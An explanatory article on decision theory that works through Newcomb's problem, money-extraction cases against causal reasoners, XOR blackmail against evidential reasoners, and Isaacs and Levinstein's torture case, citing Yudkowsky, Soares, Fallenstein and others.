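# Decision problems that extract value from evidential and functional decision theorists

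## What does it mean to extract value from a decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists broadly agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. This hardly matters in most everyday choices, because an act correlates only with what it causes. It matters much more when somebody can predict the act, because they can then design offers around the prediction. Extracting value from a decision theory means setting up such a choice so that an agent who follows the theory faithfully, and knows all the rules, hands something over or ends up with less than it could have had.

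### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing, and has since left. Its forecasts of this kind have been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this and cares only about money, so dollars can stand in for utility.

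One way to compare the choices is by what each indicates about the prediction. Given that the agent one-boxes, there is a 99% chance of the million, which is worth $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, there is a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, which is worth $11,000. By this reasoning, the agent should one-box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the figures for a predictor with only 75% accuracy, and one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff, at $750,000 compared with $251,000.

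The other way starts from the fact that the money is already in the opaque box or already absent. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and knows what is inside. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the one-boxer is acting against advice that it knows any fully informed friend would give.

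One-boxers often reply that they are the ones with the millions, a taunt that the philosopher David Lewis named "Why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers answer that the people who left with $1,000 never had a million in front of them to take. Schwarz compares the problem to a pair of buttons marked "dark" and "blonde", where pressing the button that matches one's hair pays a million to blondes and a thousand to everybody else. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but this gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it. The two sides have disputed for more than fifty years whether Newcomb's problem resembles the buttons. One difference is that an agent can choose how many boxes to take but can't choose its hair colour.

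### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

The two lines of reasoning belong to evidential decision theory (EDT), on which an agent should choose the act whose performance would be the best news, and causal decision theory (CDT), on which it should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, put both into one formula, following Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020). Divide the state of the world into background factors K, which the act does not influence, and downstream factors C, which it does. Write u for the value of an outcome. The value of an act A is then

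EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) × Σ_C Pr(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

The inner sum, which is the same in both lines, gives the value of doing A if the background is K. The only difference is that EDT weights each K by its probability given A, while CDT weights it by its unconditional probability. In Newcomb's problem, K is the content of the opaque box. With Pr(full | one-box) = 0.99 and Pr(full | two-box) = 0.01, the EDT line gives the earlier figures of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The CDT line uses the same probability p that the box is full for both acts, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

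Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that the equation for this looks just like the CDT one. The two theories differ in how they divide K from C. For a causal reasoner, K is everything the physical act doesn't affect, whereas for a functional reasoner it is everything that doesn't depend on what the procedure outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. A good predictor is related to the agent in the same way. Its forecast, and therefore the content of the box, belongs to C instead of K for the functional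 reasoner, who one-boxes as a result.

FDT differs from EDT, as a medical case shows. Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Schwarz's version, smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 10; the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it does not. The EDT formula gives smoking a value of −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining a value of −10 × 0.2 = −2, so the evidential reasoner abstains. The CDT formula uses the same chance of cancer for both acts, so smoking comes out ahead by 1. The functional reasoner also smokes, because the gene neither runs nor predicts anyone's decision procedure. (Defenders of EDT have a well-known reply, the "tickle defence", which holds that a person who feels the craving already has the evidence of the gene, and smoking adds none.) EDT takes into account every correlation between the act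 and background conditions, CDT takes into account none, and FDT takes into account those that run through the agent's own reasoning.

It is unclear how anyone would find out which correlations those are. A functional reasoner has to evaluate the option it will not take by imagining that a fixed procedure yields an output it does not in fact yield, which is rather like imagining a different answer to a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what else would then change, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, go further and say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. The cases that follow stipulate who is predicting whom, which mostly avoids this difficulty.

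### Choosing a policy before the evidence

The formulas above rank single acts, whereas updateless decision theory (UDT) ranks policies, which are rules that assign a choice to every situation the agent might face. Wei Dai sketched UDT in a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because Yudkowsky had not yet published his timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT.

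In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) describes an agent that chooses a policy before observing anything. It uses its prior probabilities to compute the expected utility of every possible policy and picks the best one. When an observation arrives, the agent takes the act that the policy assigns to it, without recalculating. An evidential reasoner instead updates on the observation first and then looks for the best act.

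Dai's first version also chose acts one at a time from the prior, which turned out to be a bug. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page illustrates it with an agent that sees a coin land and then asks for either $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, would ask for a different amount. An agent that chooses its answers to heads and tails separately can get stuck asking for $10 because it expects the simulation to do the same, while an agent that chooses both answers together always asks for $20.

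Other theories can also be called *updateless*. MacDermott and colleagues treat updatelessness as a separate choice from the one between evidential, causal and functional reasoning, which gives six theories. One is updateless EDT, which applies the evidential formula to whole policies from the prior. They class FDT itself as updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares's printed formula for FDT selects only the output for the current observation, though they mention in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects a whole policy.

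In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave the $1,000 in the first. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent whose policy is to take both boxes no matter what finds the second box empty 99% of the time, and its policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 when the second box is full, and to take it otherwise, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. These are *ex ante* values, meaning the expected value of a policy computed before any evidence about the case has come in.

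Suppose an agent sees that two boxes are both full. Taking both is worth $1,001,000, and taking one is worth $1,000,000. No uncertainty remains, so Pr(K | A) is 1 for either act, and the evidential and causal agents both take two boxes. The updateless and functional agents leave the $1,000.

The two calculations differ because they cover different possibilities. Leaving the $1,000 is a pure cost to an agent who can see the million. The policy raises the chance of seeing a million from 1% to 99%, but this is no further help to an agent who already sees it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that those who take one box here mostly end up with a million, but still calls their choice irrational because each of them could have had a guaranteed extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evidential and causal agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave the thousand,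 and that if this commitment is rational, so is acting as though one had made it. This last step is contested, because one can agree that committing in advance would have been rational without agreeing that the reasons for doing so still apply at the time of choice. The dispute is sharpest in counterfactual mugging, where an updateless agent pays after losing a coin toss because it would have received a larger sum had the coin landed the other way.

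"Before the evidence" can also leave open whether ex ante value is assessed causally or evidentially. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner will refuse to commit to one-boxing at any point in its life, because the prediction has already been made. They therefore use an evidential notion of ex ante value, and the figures here are calculated the same way.

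### The offer that takes money from causal reasoners

Critics of CDT have long wanted a stronger case than Newcomb's problem, in which the two-boxer still gains $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) provides one. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe her predictions are 75% accurate.

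Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. The seller collects $1 and pays out $0.75 on average, so she gains $0.25 per sale. An evidential reasoner therefore declines to buy. A causal reasoner must estimate the probability that each box contains money without treating his purchase as evidence. Let p0, p1 and p2 be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p0 + p2, and box 2 with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of being full. He expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

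A second version makes the loss certain. On Monday the seller, who has already made her prediction, offers not to show the buyer the boxes on Tuesday if he pays her $0.20. The buyer, a causal reasoner, expects on Monday, as an outsider would, that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20, although refusing both offers would have cost him nothing.

Defenders of CDT can object that the buyer might make himself unpredictable, say by tossing a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only needs to do slightly better than chance, provided she adjusts the $3, and that she could empty the boxes if she sees the buyer randomise. The objection has some force against a single set-up but little against the general worry. The buyer loses because he ignores a correlation between his act and the background that is relevant to what he will get. In the cases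 against EDT, by contrast, the agent loses by counting a correlation that does it no good. An updateless agent can lose by declining to use what it has learned.

### Four things called exploitation

Writers on these cases use "exploit" and "extract" for at least four different results, and an objection based on one result may not work when based on another.

A *sure loss* is a loss that occurs however the uncertain facts turn out, like the Monday fee. The classic form is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Some people don't call it a Dutch book when the bookmaker knows more than the bettor, as the seller seems to. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this objection by having a third party make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller never looks inside.

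If the buyer has not paid on Monday, he suffers an *expected loss where declining was free* on Tuesday. This charge is weaker than that of a sure loss because he might get lucky, and because someone has to say whose expectations count, which is precisely what evidential and causal reasoners disagree about.

An agent has a *shortfall* when it earns less than another decision procedure would in the same set-up, whether or not it loses any money. A two-boxer who gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem has a shortfall. Problems that produce shortfalls are easy to construct. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option, and a predictor could reward exactly the agents who follow it and punish everyone else. Whether such a problem is fair is a separate question. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that this kind of set-up provides no general way to make an agent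 lose money it could have kept. Running Newcomb's problem is not a way to make a profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer think voluntary losses matter more in practice, because they give other people a motive to look for victims.

The last case is *payment for something that has no effect*. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a prisoner who pays $1 to rig a signal light, which changes what he will learn from the light about his fate but not the fate itself. He chooses well by the EDT formula, because paying makes good news more likely. The letter in XOR blackmail works on an evidential reasoner in much the same way, except that the blackmailer collects the money.

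## Why does an evidential reasoner pay in XOR blackmail?

A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have infested his house. If the rumour is true, the damage will cost him $1,000,000, and he has no way of checking. A predictor, greedy but with a strong reputation for honesty, finds out whether he has termites. She then forecasts what he would do on receiving a certain letter from her, and uses the forecast to decide whether to send it. In the letter she tells him that she has written to him if and only if exactly one of these is true:

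- (i) he has no termites, and he will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- (ii) he has termites, and he will not pay.

The letter arrives. Should he pay?

This is the version of XOR blackmail that Yudkowsky and Soares use. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of the statements "you have termites" and "you will pay" is true. Yudkowsky reasonably objects to the word "blackmail", because people don't normally use it for anything like this. A blackmailer threatens to do harm unless the victim pays, but this predictor didn't bring the termites and will do nothing to the house if the owner throws her letter away.

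A causal reasoner refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, where paying prevents nothing, but does pay when paying would stop a real threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who releases a computer virus that will crash the market unless an agent wires $100 million within a day. The researcher releases it only when sure that the agent will pay. Since paying stops the virus, a causal reasoner pays.

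### How the three reasoners respond to the letter

Suppose for now that the predictor is never wrong. An evidential reasoner who has received the letter compares his expected loss given that he pays with his expected loss given that he refuses. If he pays, (i) must be true, so Pr(termites | letter, pay) = 0 and he loses $1,000. If he refuses, (ii) must be true, so Pr(termites | letter, refuse) = 1 and he loses $1,000,000. He pays because his expected loss is $999,000 lower given that he pays.

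A causal reasoner also learns from the letter, and may well conclude that he has termites. But he uses the same probability of termites, q, for both acts, because paying has no effect on termites. Paying is worth −$1,000 − q × $1,000,000 and refusing is worth −q × $1,000,000, so he refuses. If he knows he always reasons this way, he will be certain from the letter that his house is infested, and he will still refuse.

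A functional reasoner also refuses, but for a different reason. He asks what would follow if his decision procedure, given this letter as input, returned "pay", and what would follow if it returned "refuse". The predictor has modelled that procedure, so its output affects whether she sends the letter, but not whether he has termites. Being someone who pays would only change the circumstances in which the letter arrives, which is worth nothing to him.

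Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the causal and functional reasoners by imagining that both have refused to pay and then found termites. If asked what would have happened had he paid, the causal reasoner will answer that the letter would still have come, the house would still have been infested, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. He is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. The functional reasoner will answer that if he had paid, the predictor would never have sent him the letter.

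### What it costs to be someone who pays

Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives, and assume that people who would pay are as likely to have termites as people who would refuse. There are then four possible histories.

| | Termites (probability p) | No termites (probability 1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; pays $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 |
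| Refuser | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | p × $1,000,000 |

Payers and refusers have termites equally often, but the payer also loses $1,000 with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.01, the payer loses $10,990 on average and the refuser loses $10,000. The predictor therefore collects an average of $990 from each payer and gives him nothing in return.

Someone who refuses to pay gets the letter only when his house has termites, so it gives him a free and completely reliable warning to call an exterminator, whereas someone who pays gets it only when his house is sound. A predictor who wants money will therefore look for evidential reasoners with sound houses. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any sufficiently competent predictor can reliably extract money from evidential reasoners by presenting them with well-chosen good news.

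Yudkowsky and Soares note that the predictor can be fallible, but they do not work through the figures. In this example, p is still 0.01 and the predictor forecasts the owner's response correctly 99% of the time, whether or not he has termites. She writes if she finds no termites and forecasts payment, or if she finds termites and forecasts refusal.

A payer can now receive the letter in two ways. Either he has no termites and she correctly predicts that he will pay, which has probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, or he has termites and she wrongly predicts that he will refuse, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. His chance of termites given the letter is therefore 0.0001 / 0.9802, or about 0.0001. A refuser receives the letter if he has termites and she predicts correctly (0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099), or if he has no termites and she predicts wrongly (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). These cases are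 equally likely, so a refuser who gets the letter has a 0.5 chance of termites.

Once he has the letter, the evidential reasoner expects to lose about $1,100 if he pays and $500,000 if he refuses. He therefore pays, and he would have paid almost half a million if the blackmailer had asked for it. Before any letter arrives, he has a 0.9802 chance of getting one, so being a payer costs him about $980 on average. His overall chance of termites is still 1%, the same as if he were a refuser.

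The blackmailer doesn't need to be good at predicting. If she is right only 52% of the time, the chance of termites given the letter is about 1.08% for a refuser and 0.92% for a payer. For a million-dollar infestation, that is a difference of nearly $1,600 in expected damage. This is more than she demands, so the evidential reasoner pays. A policy of paying costs him about $520 on average.

### Where the case comes from

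Benja Fallenstein devised the case with Nate Soares and first described it in a forum post, under a username and with much larger sums. Benya_Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, imagines an artificial agent that trades on the stock market and follows EDT. It has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him out, in which case it would lose $150 million. An AI researcher, whom the agent knows to be trustworthy and good at predicting it, has access to its source code and can find out about the scandal. The researcher proceeds in three steps:

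1. Find out whether there is a scandal.
2. Work out whether the agent would hand over $100 million if asked for it in the next step.
3. Send the agent an e-mail that explains the whole procedure and asks for the $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and it would not.

Given the e-mail, paying means that there is no scandal and the agent is out $100 million. Refusing means that there is one and the agent is out $150 million. So it pays. (The researcher spends the money on looking for better decision theories.)

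The low probability of the scandal makes this version especially embarrassing. Before the e-mail, the agent's expected loss from the scandal is 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000. Fallenstein points out that the researcher could sell the agent the information, but not for much. It could hardly be worth more than that $600,000. By sending the e-mail instead, the researcher collects $100 million with probability 0.996.

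The post originally described this as a way to "money-pump" evidential reasoners. Daniel Dewey commented that he found it more illuminating to think of an EDT agent as wanting to manage the news and paying someone else for the chance to do so, and Fallenstein changed the wording. As Dewey understood the term, a money pump can take an arbitrary amount from its victim, for instance by leading him repeatedly around a cycle of preferences. XOR blackmail can take only a limited amount. If the 99% predictor in the termite example keeps writing about the same house, and her errors are independent, the owner puts his chance of termites at about 0.0001 after paying once. On a second letter, refusing would raise it to about 0.01, an expected loss of $10,000, so he pays again. On a third, refusing would raise it only to about 0.0001, an expected loss of about $100, so he refuses, and she needs a new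 rumour to collect more.

Soares and Fallenstein kept the scandal and the sums of money when they wrote the case up as the "Evidential Blackmail problem". They called the evidential reasoning flawed because the agent's choice does not affect whether the scandal has occurred. The termites appear in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a conference paper by Soares and Levinstein (2017), as the main objection to EDT. Its abstract describes the counterexamples to EDT and CDT as "fatal", but the abstract of the journal version, published under the same title (Levinstein and Soares 2020), mentions only "counterexamples".

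In the 2017 paper, the functional reasoner argues from dominance. If there are termites, a payer loses $1,001,000 and a refuser loses $1,000,000; if there are none, a payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses nothing. This slightly overstates the case for refusing when the predictor is infallible, because someone disposed to pay never gets the letter if they have termites, and so never pays. From the functional point of view, refusing is then better if there are no termites and equally good if there are, which is still enough to recommend it.

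### "But nobody who gets the letter and pays has termites"

Soares and Levinstein expect some readers to feel tempted to pay, and some people defend paying outright. These defenders point out that once the letter has arrived, only two of the four histories remain possible. Either the owner pays and his house is fine, or he refuses and his house is infested with termites. Recipients who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so the defenders conclude that it is better to pay.

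In a population of 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers, with p at 0.01 and an infallible predictor, 100 people in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. Among the people who get letters, payers therefore look far luckier than refusers, but only because she did not write to the 100 payers with termites or the 9,900 refusers without them. In total, the payers lose $109.9 million and the refusers lose $100 million.

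Because the predictor is infallible, a letter, a payment and termites cannot all occur together. Some defenders of paying reply that someone who holds the letter and pays has therefore, in a sense, made sure that there are no termites. But any termites were there before the predictor wrote the letter. If a man has termites and would pay, the predictor doesn't send him a letter.

A better defense is that the owner should go by what is likely given everything he knows, including that he received the letter. He is choosing only for himself, not for 10,000 people, so those who never received a letter don't matter to his decision. This position is consistent. A critic may reply that paying does badly when judged before any letter arrives, but the evidential reasoner no longer applies that standard once he has updated on the letter.

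Paying is still awkward for an evidential reasoner, because he can't defend it with his best argument from Newcomb's problem. There, one-boxers can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, and the comparison covers everyone who faces the predictor. In XOR blackmail, payers are richer only among people who have received a letter, and who receives one depends on who would pay. If he had been asked beforehand, the evidential reasoner would have chosen, by his own formula, to be someone who refuses, and he would gladly have bound himself to refuse or arranged to throw away the blackmailer's letters unread. Nor can he say that the letter told him something he hadn't allowed for, since he foresaw this very letter and still wanted to refuse.

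The causal objection does not depend on what he wanted earlier. Suppose a friend has looked under the floorboards. Whatever she found, she will advise him to keep the $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who had seen inside the boxes would likewise advise taking both, but one-boxers can reply that one-boxing has the higher ex ante value. That reply is unavailable here because the ex ante calculation agrees with the friend's advice. This is why causal and functional reasoners both refuse to pay, although they disagree about Newcomb's problem, and it makes XOR blackmail a cleaner objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem is.

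### The tickle defence

An older strategy for defending EDT is to deny that a self-aware evidential reasoner would see the troublesome correlation. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it in the 1980s for cases like the smoking gene, where the agent has already learned the bad news from the craving (the "tickle").

Suppose the agent in the earlier smoking example notices its craving, which alone puts the probability of cancer at 0.8. Smoking is still worth −7, but the value of abstaining falls from −2 to −10 × 0.8 = −8. The evidential reasoner therefore smokes, as the causal reasoner does. The craving "screens off" the act from the disease, meaning that the two are independent once the craving is known.

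Even the critics think this works. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the smoking case was unfair to EDT to begin with. In a population of evidential reasoners, nobody smokes, so there is no correlation between smoking and the gene. To restore the correlation, one has to put the agent among people who decide differently and keep it from knowing either this or its own desires. They recommend that philosophers drop the example. Fallenstein had the same misgiving, since an artificial agent would presumably know its own utility function, and looked for a case that didn't depend on such ignorance.

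According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the evidential reasoner pays in XOR blackmail "even if she has perfect self-knowledge". In the smoking case, a craving stands between the act and the bad news. No craving or inclination does so here, because an infallible predictor forecasts what the owner will actually do. If he gets the letter, feels a powerful urge to pay and then refuses at the last moment, the predictor foresaw the refusal, and he has termites. Knowing his inclinations gives him a good idea of what he will do, but Pr(termites | letter, refuse) is still 1 and Pr(termites | letter, pay) is still 0.

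Richard Jeffrey's ratification, another well-known repair to EDT, fails in the same way. It requires an agent to choose an act that still looks best assuming he has decided on it. An owner who assumes he has decided to pay will still think that actually refusing would mean he has termites, so the decision to pay passes the test.

This result depends heavily on the stipulation that she forecasts the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a trivial exercise to put a fallible predictor in her place, but whether he still pays depends on why the predictor errs. If she tracks what the owner will finally do and sometimes slips, the earlier figures still hold and he pays. Suppose instead that she reads his inclination perfectly, and is wrong 1% of the time because 1% of people act against their inclination on a whim. An owner who notices that he is inclined to pay can infer that she forecast payment,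 and therefore that he has no termites. Refusing would be a whim she didn't foresee, and it would save him $1,000. An owner who notices that he is inclined to refuse can infer that he does have termites, and that paying would be a waste. In both cases the inclination screens off the act, as the craving did, so an evidential reasoner who knows his own inclination will refuse.

So the tickle defence can keep an evidential reasoner from paying in some versions of the case, but the same reasoning applies in Newcomb's problem. If that predictor also reads inclinations, an agent who notices that he is inclined to one-box can infer that the million is already there, so he may as well take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that versions of EDT with a tickle defence or a ratification requirement do two-box. Fallenstein built XOR blackmail on the same mechanism that makes evidential reasoners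 one-box, so a defence that blocks one tends to block the other. To get the million in Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner has to treat his act as evidence of what the predictor forecast even when he knows what he is inclined to do, and if he reasons that way he will also pay when he receives the blackmail letter.

Abram Demski, commenting on Benya_Fallenstein's post, considered an argument that knowing its own type could lead an agent to refuse. Suppose the trading agent knows that it is the type that pays. Then it knows that the researcher predicted payment, and it should go on believing that there is no scandal even when it imagines refusing. So it refuses, which contradicts the supposition. Demski didn't find this plausible, because when the agent supposes that it refuses, it is more likely to conclude that it was never the paying type and that the researcher knew it.

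He also noted that designers may have to prevent an agent from being certain of its own choice, because the EDT formula is undefined for an act with probability zero. One way to do this is a "chicken rule", which makes the agent do something else if it can prove that it will take a particular action. An agent with this rule can't be certain that it will pay, but it can be certain that the researcher has predicted it correctly, so it pays.

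Yudkowsky and Soares think the owner can avoid paying only if he is completely certain that he won't pay. If he gives paying zero probability, he has no probabilities conditional on paying, so he can't compare it with refusing. Drawing on the philosopher James Joyce, they object that EDT isn't functioning as a theory of choice if it gives good results only after someone else has identified the best act and convinced the agent that it will choose it.

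Being less than certain of one's choice can make matters worse. In another of their examples, an agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, in which case it needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If an evidential reasoner is almost sure that it will take the $1, it regards taking the $100 as a sign that it has been struck, which would mean a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1, and its belief about the $100 is accurate, because it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck it. A homeowner who is almost sure that he will refuse the letter's demand is no safer. If he supposes that he pays after all, because of a cosmic ray or anything else, he must also suppose that the infallible predictor foresaw this and that his house therefore has no termites.

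## Will an evidential reasoner pay only to change the news?

The homeowner who pays $1,000 after the termite letter gains only a better opinion of his house. Critics suspected EDT of recommending such acts long before anyone had thought of XOR blackmail. They usually compare it to the ostrich, which supposedly meets danger by burying its head in the sand. In *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in 1972, Stalnaker considers an act that is evidence for a desirable state but does nothing to bring it about. He remarks that "only an ostrich would count this" as a reason to perform the act. He adds that by one-boxing in Newcomb's problem he could have changed the fair odds for a bet on the million, but not the facts. Lewis made the same complaint in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), where he objected to "an irrational policy of managing the news". He also wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich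 as rational".

Isaacs and Levinstein think that Lewis was right about EDT, but that his example, Newcomb's problem, can't show it. Philosophers still disagree about what to do in that problem, so one-boxing doesn't prove that an agent is irrational. An agent can also one-box without any interest in the news. A functional reasoner takes one box because it thinks the output of its procedure influences the forecast. A causal theorist can accuse it of believing in strange kinds of influence, but not of managing the news. An agent who one-boxes because of cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, isn't managing the news either. That theory says, roughly, that an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life.

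To support the charge, we therefore need a case where an evidential reasoner does something plainly wasteful and these other one-boxers don't. XOR blackmail comes close, and Isaacs and Levinstein count it in Lewis's favour. But they would prefer a case without an exotic predictor, and they want the agent to tamper with the signal himself.

### Torture

A fiendish organisation has abducted a man called John. He knows how his captors will proceed:

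1. They toss a fair coin in private. If it lands heads, they will eventually set him free unharmed. If it lands tails, they will torture him brutally.
2. In round 1, they show him a flash of light. After heads, it is green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. After tails, it is red with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1.
3. If the light is green, he has nothing to decide. If it is red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it is sure to flash red in any later round.
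4. They erase his memory of the round.
5. Round 2 runs in the same way, except that the light is certain to be red if he rigged the device in round 1. There is no round 3, so a payment in round 2 achieves nothing.

John is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees a red light. He is in his cell, looking at a red light, and can't tell which round it is. He cares a little about money and far more about avoiding torture.

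A causal reasoner keeps the dollar because nothing he does now can change how the coin landed. A functional reasoner also keeps it, because his decision procedure has no influence on the coin.

An evidential reasoner first supposes that he refuses. In that case he always refuses, every flash is honest, and a red light means a 90% chance of torture. He then supposes that he pays. In that case he always pays when he sees red, so the two flashes must be red and red, or green and red. If both are red, the chance of torture is still 90%, because the first flash was honest and the second carried no information. If they are green and red, the chance is only 50%, because both flashes were honest and they cancel out. Unless he is certain that this is round 1, his credence in torture given that he pays is therefore between 50% and 90%. That is better news than he gets by refusing, so he pays.

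All of the improvement comes from the possibility that this is round 2. If it is round 1, the flash is accurate whatever he does, and the chance of torture is 0.9 whether he pays or not. If it is round 2, paying the dollar is too late to affect anything, but it is evidence that he would also have paid in round 1, so he may have caused the red light himself. The chance of torture given that he pays then falls to about 0.84.

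Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer. A company predicts her migraines and warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will send her false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Even an evidential reasoner won't buy this, because the fee leaves the number of migraines unchanged. But if she has just received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee in the past. Similarly, John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

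Suppose the organisation does this to 200 prisoners who would pay and 200 who would refuse, and half the coins in each group land tails. On average, the results are as follows.

| | 200 refusers | 200 payers |
|---|---|---|
| Red flashes shown to prisoners facing torture | 180 | 189 |
| Red flashes shown to prisoners facing release | 20 | 29 |
| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 86.7% |
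| Prisoners who see red at least once | 118 | 118 |
| Prisoners whom the captors torture | 100 | 100 |
| Total paid | $0 | $218 |

The payers have added 18 red flashes, all from prisoners who would otherwise have seen red and then green. Such prisoners are as likely to be released as tortured, so the added flashes split evenly between the two fates, while the others split nine to one toward torture. Each red flash is therefore weaker evidence of torture, but the captors torture just as many people as before. A policy of paying costs $1.09 per prisoner on average and buys nothing, so the taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers ("Why ain'cha rich?") counts against the evidential reasoner here. If his captors had asked him before round 1, he would have preferred to be a refuser.

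### The Relevance Limiting Thesis

This argument assumes that seeing the red light gives John evidence about the coin beyond the fact that he sees red at some point. Some philosophers deny this because they accept what Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, on which only evidence about what the world is like should change one's beliefs about it. "The light is red now" is partly a self-locating belief, since it depends on when "now" is. On this view, all John learns about the world is that he sees red at least once, which rules out only the possibility of two green flashes.

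If that is right, John has no reason to pay. Before the first flash, the probability that the coin lands tails and he sees red at least once is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The probability that he sees red at least once is 0.59. Neither figure depends on whether he pays, because he can rig the device only after he has seen a red light, so his credence in torture is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 0.84, either way. The table's fourth row shows the same result. In each group, 118 prisoners see red at least once, and 99 of them are facing torture.

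Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the thesis would defeat their argument, but they say that the general consensus is against it. If the captors replaced each green flash with the sequence green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red, a red light would still seem to favour tails. But John would be certain to see both colours, so the thesis has the peculiar consequence that no light he sees is evidence at all.

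They also borrow a device from Titelbaum that makes the thesis irrelevant. The captors toss another fair coin. If it lands heads, the light is bright in round 1 and dim in round 2, and if tails, the order is reversed. John can no longer have the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, he learns that a dim red light occurs, which is a fact about the world that he can update on in the ordinary way.

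Suppose John pays whenever he sees a red light, whether bright or dim. He now sees a dim red light. The two coins have four equally likely combinations.

- If he faces torture and the dim light comes in round 1, it is red with probability 0.9.
- If he faces torture and the dim light comes in round 2, it is red with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, because a red light in round 1 would have led him to rig the device.
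- If he faces release and the dim light comes in round 1, it is red with probability 0.1.
- If he faces release and the dim light comes in round 2, it is red with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The probability of torture and a dim red light is ¼ × (0.9 + 0.99) = 0.4725, and the probability of a dim red light is ¼ × (0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19) = 0.545. His credence in torture is therefore 0.4725 / 0.545, or about 0.867. If he refuses, these probabilities are 0.45 and 0.5, and his credence in torture is 0.9. A bright red light gives the same results.

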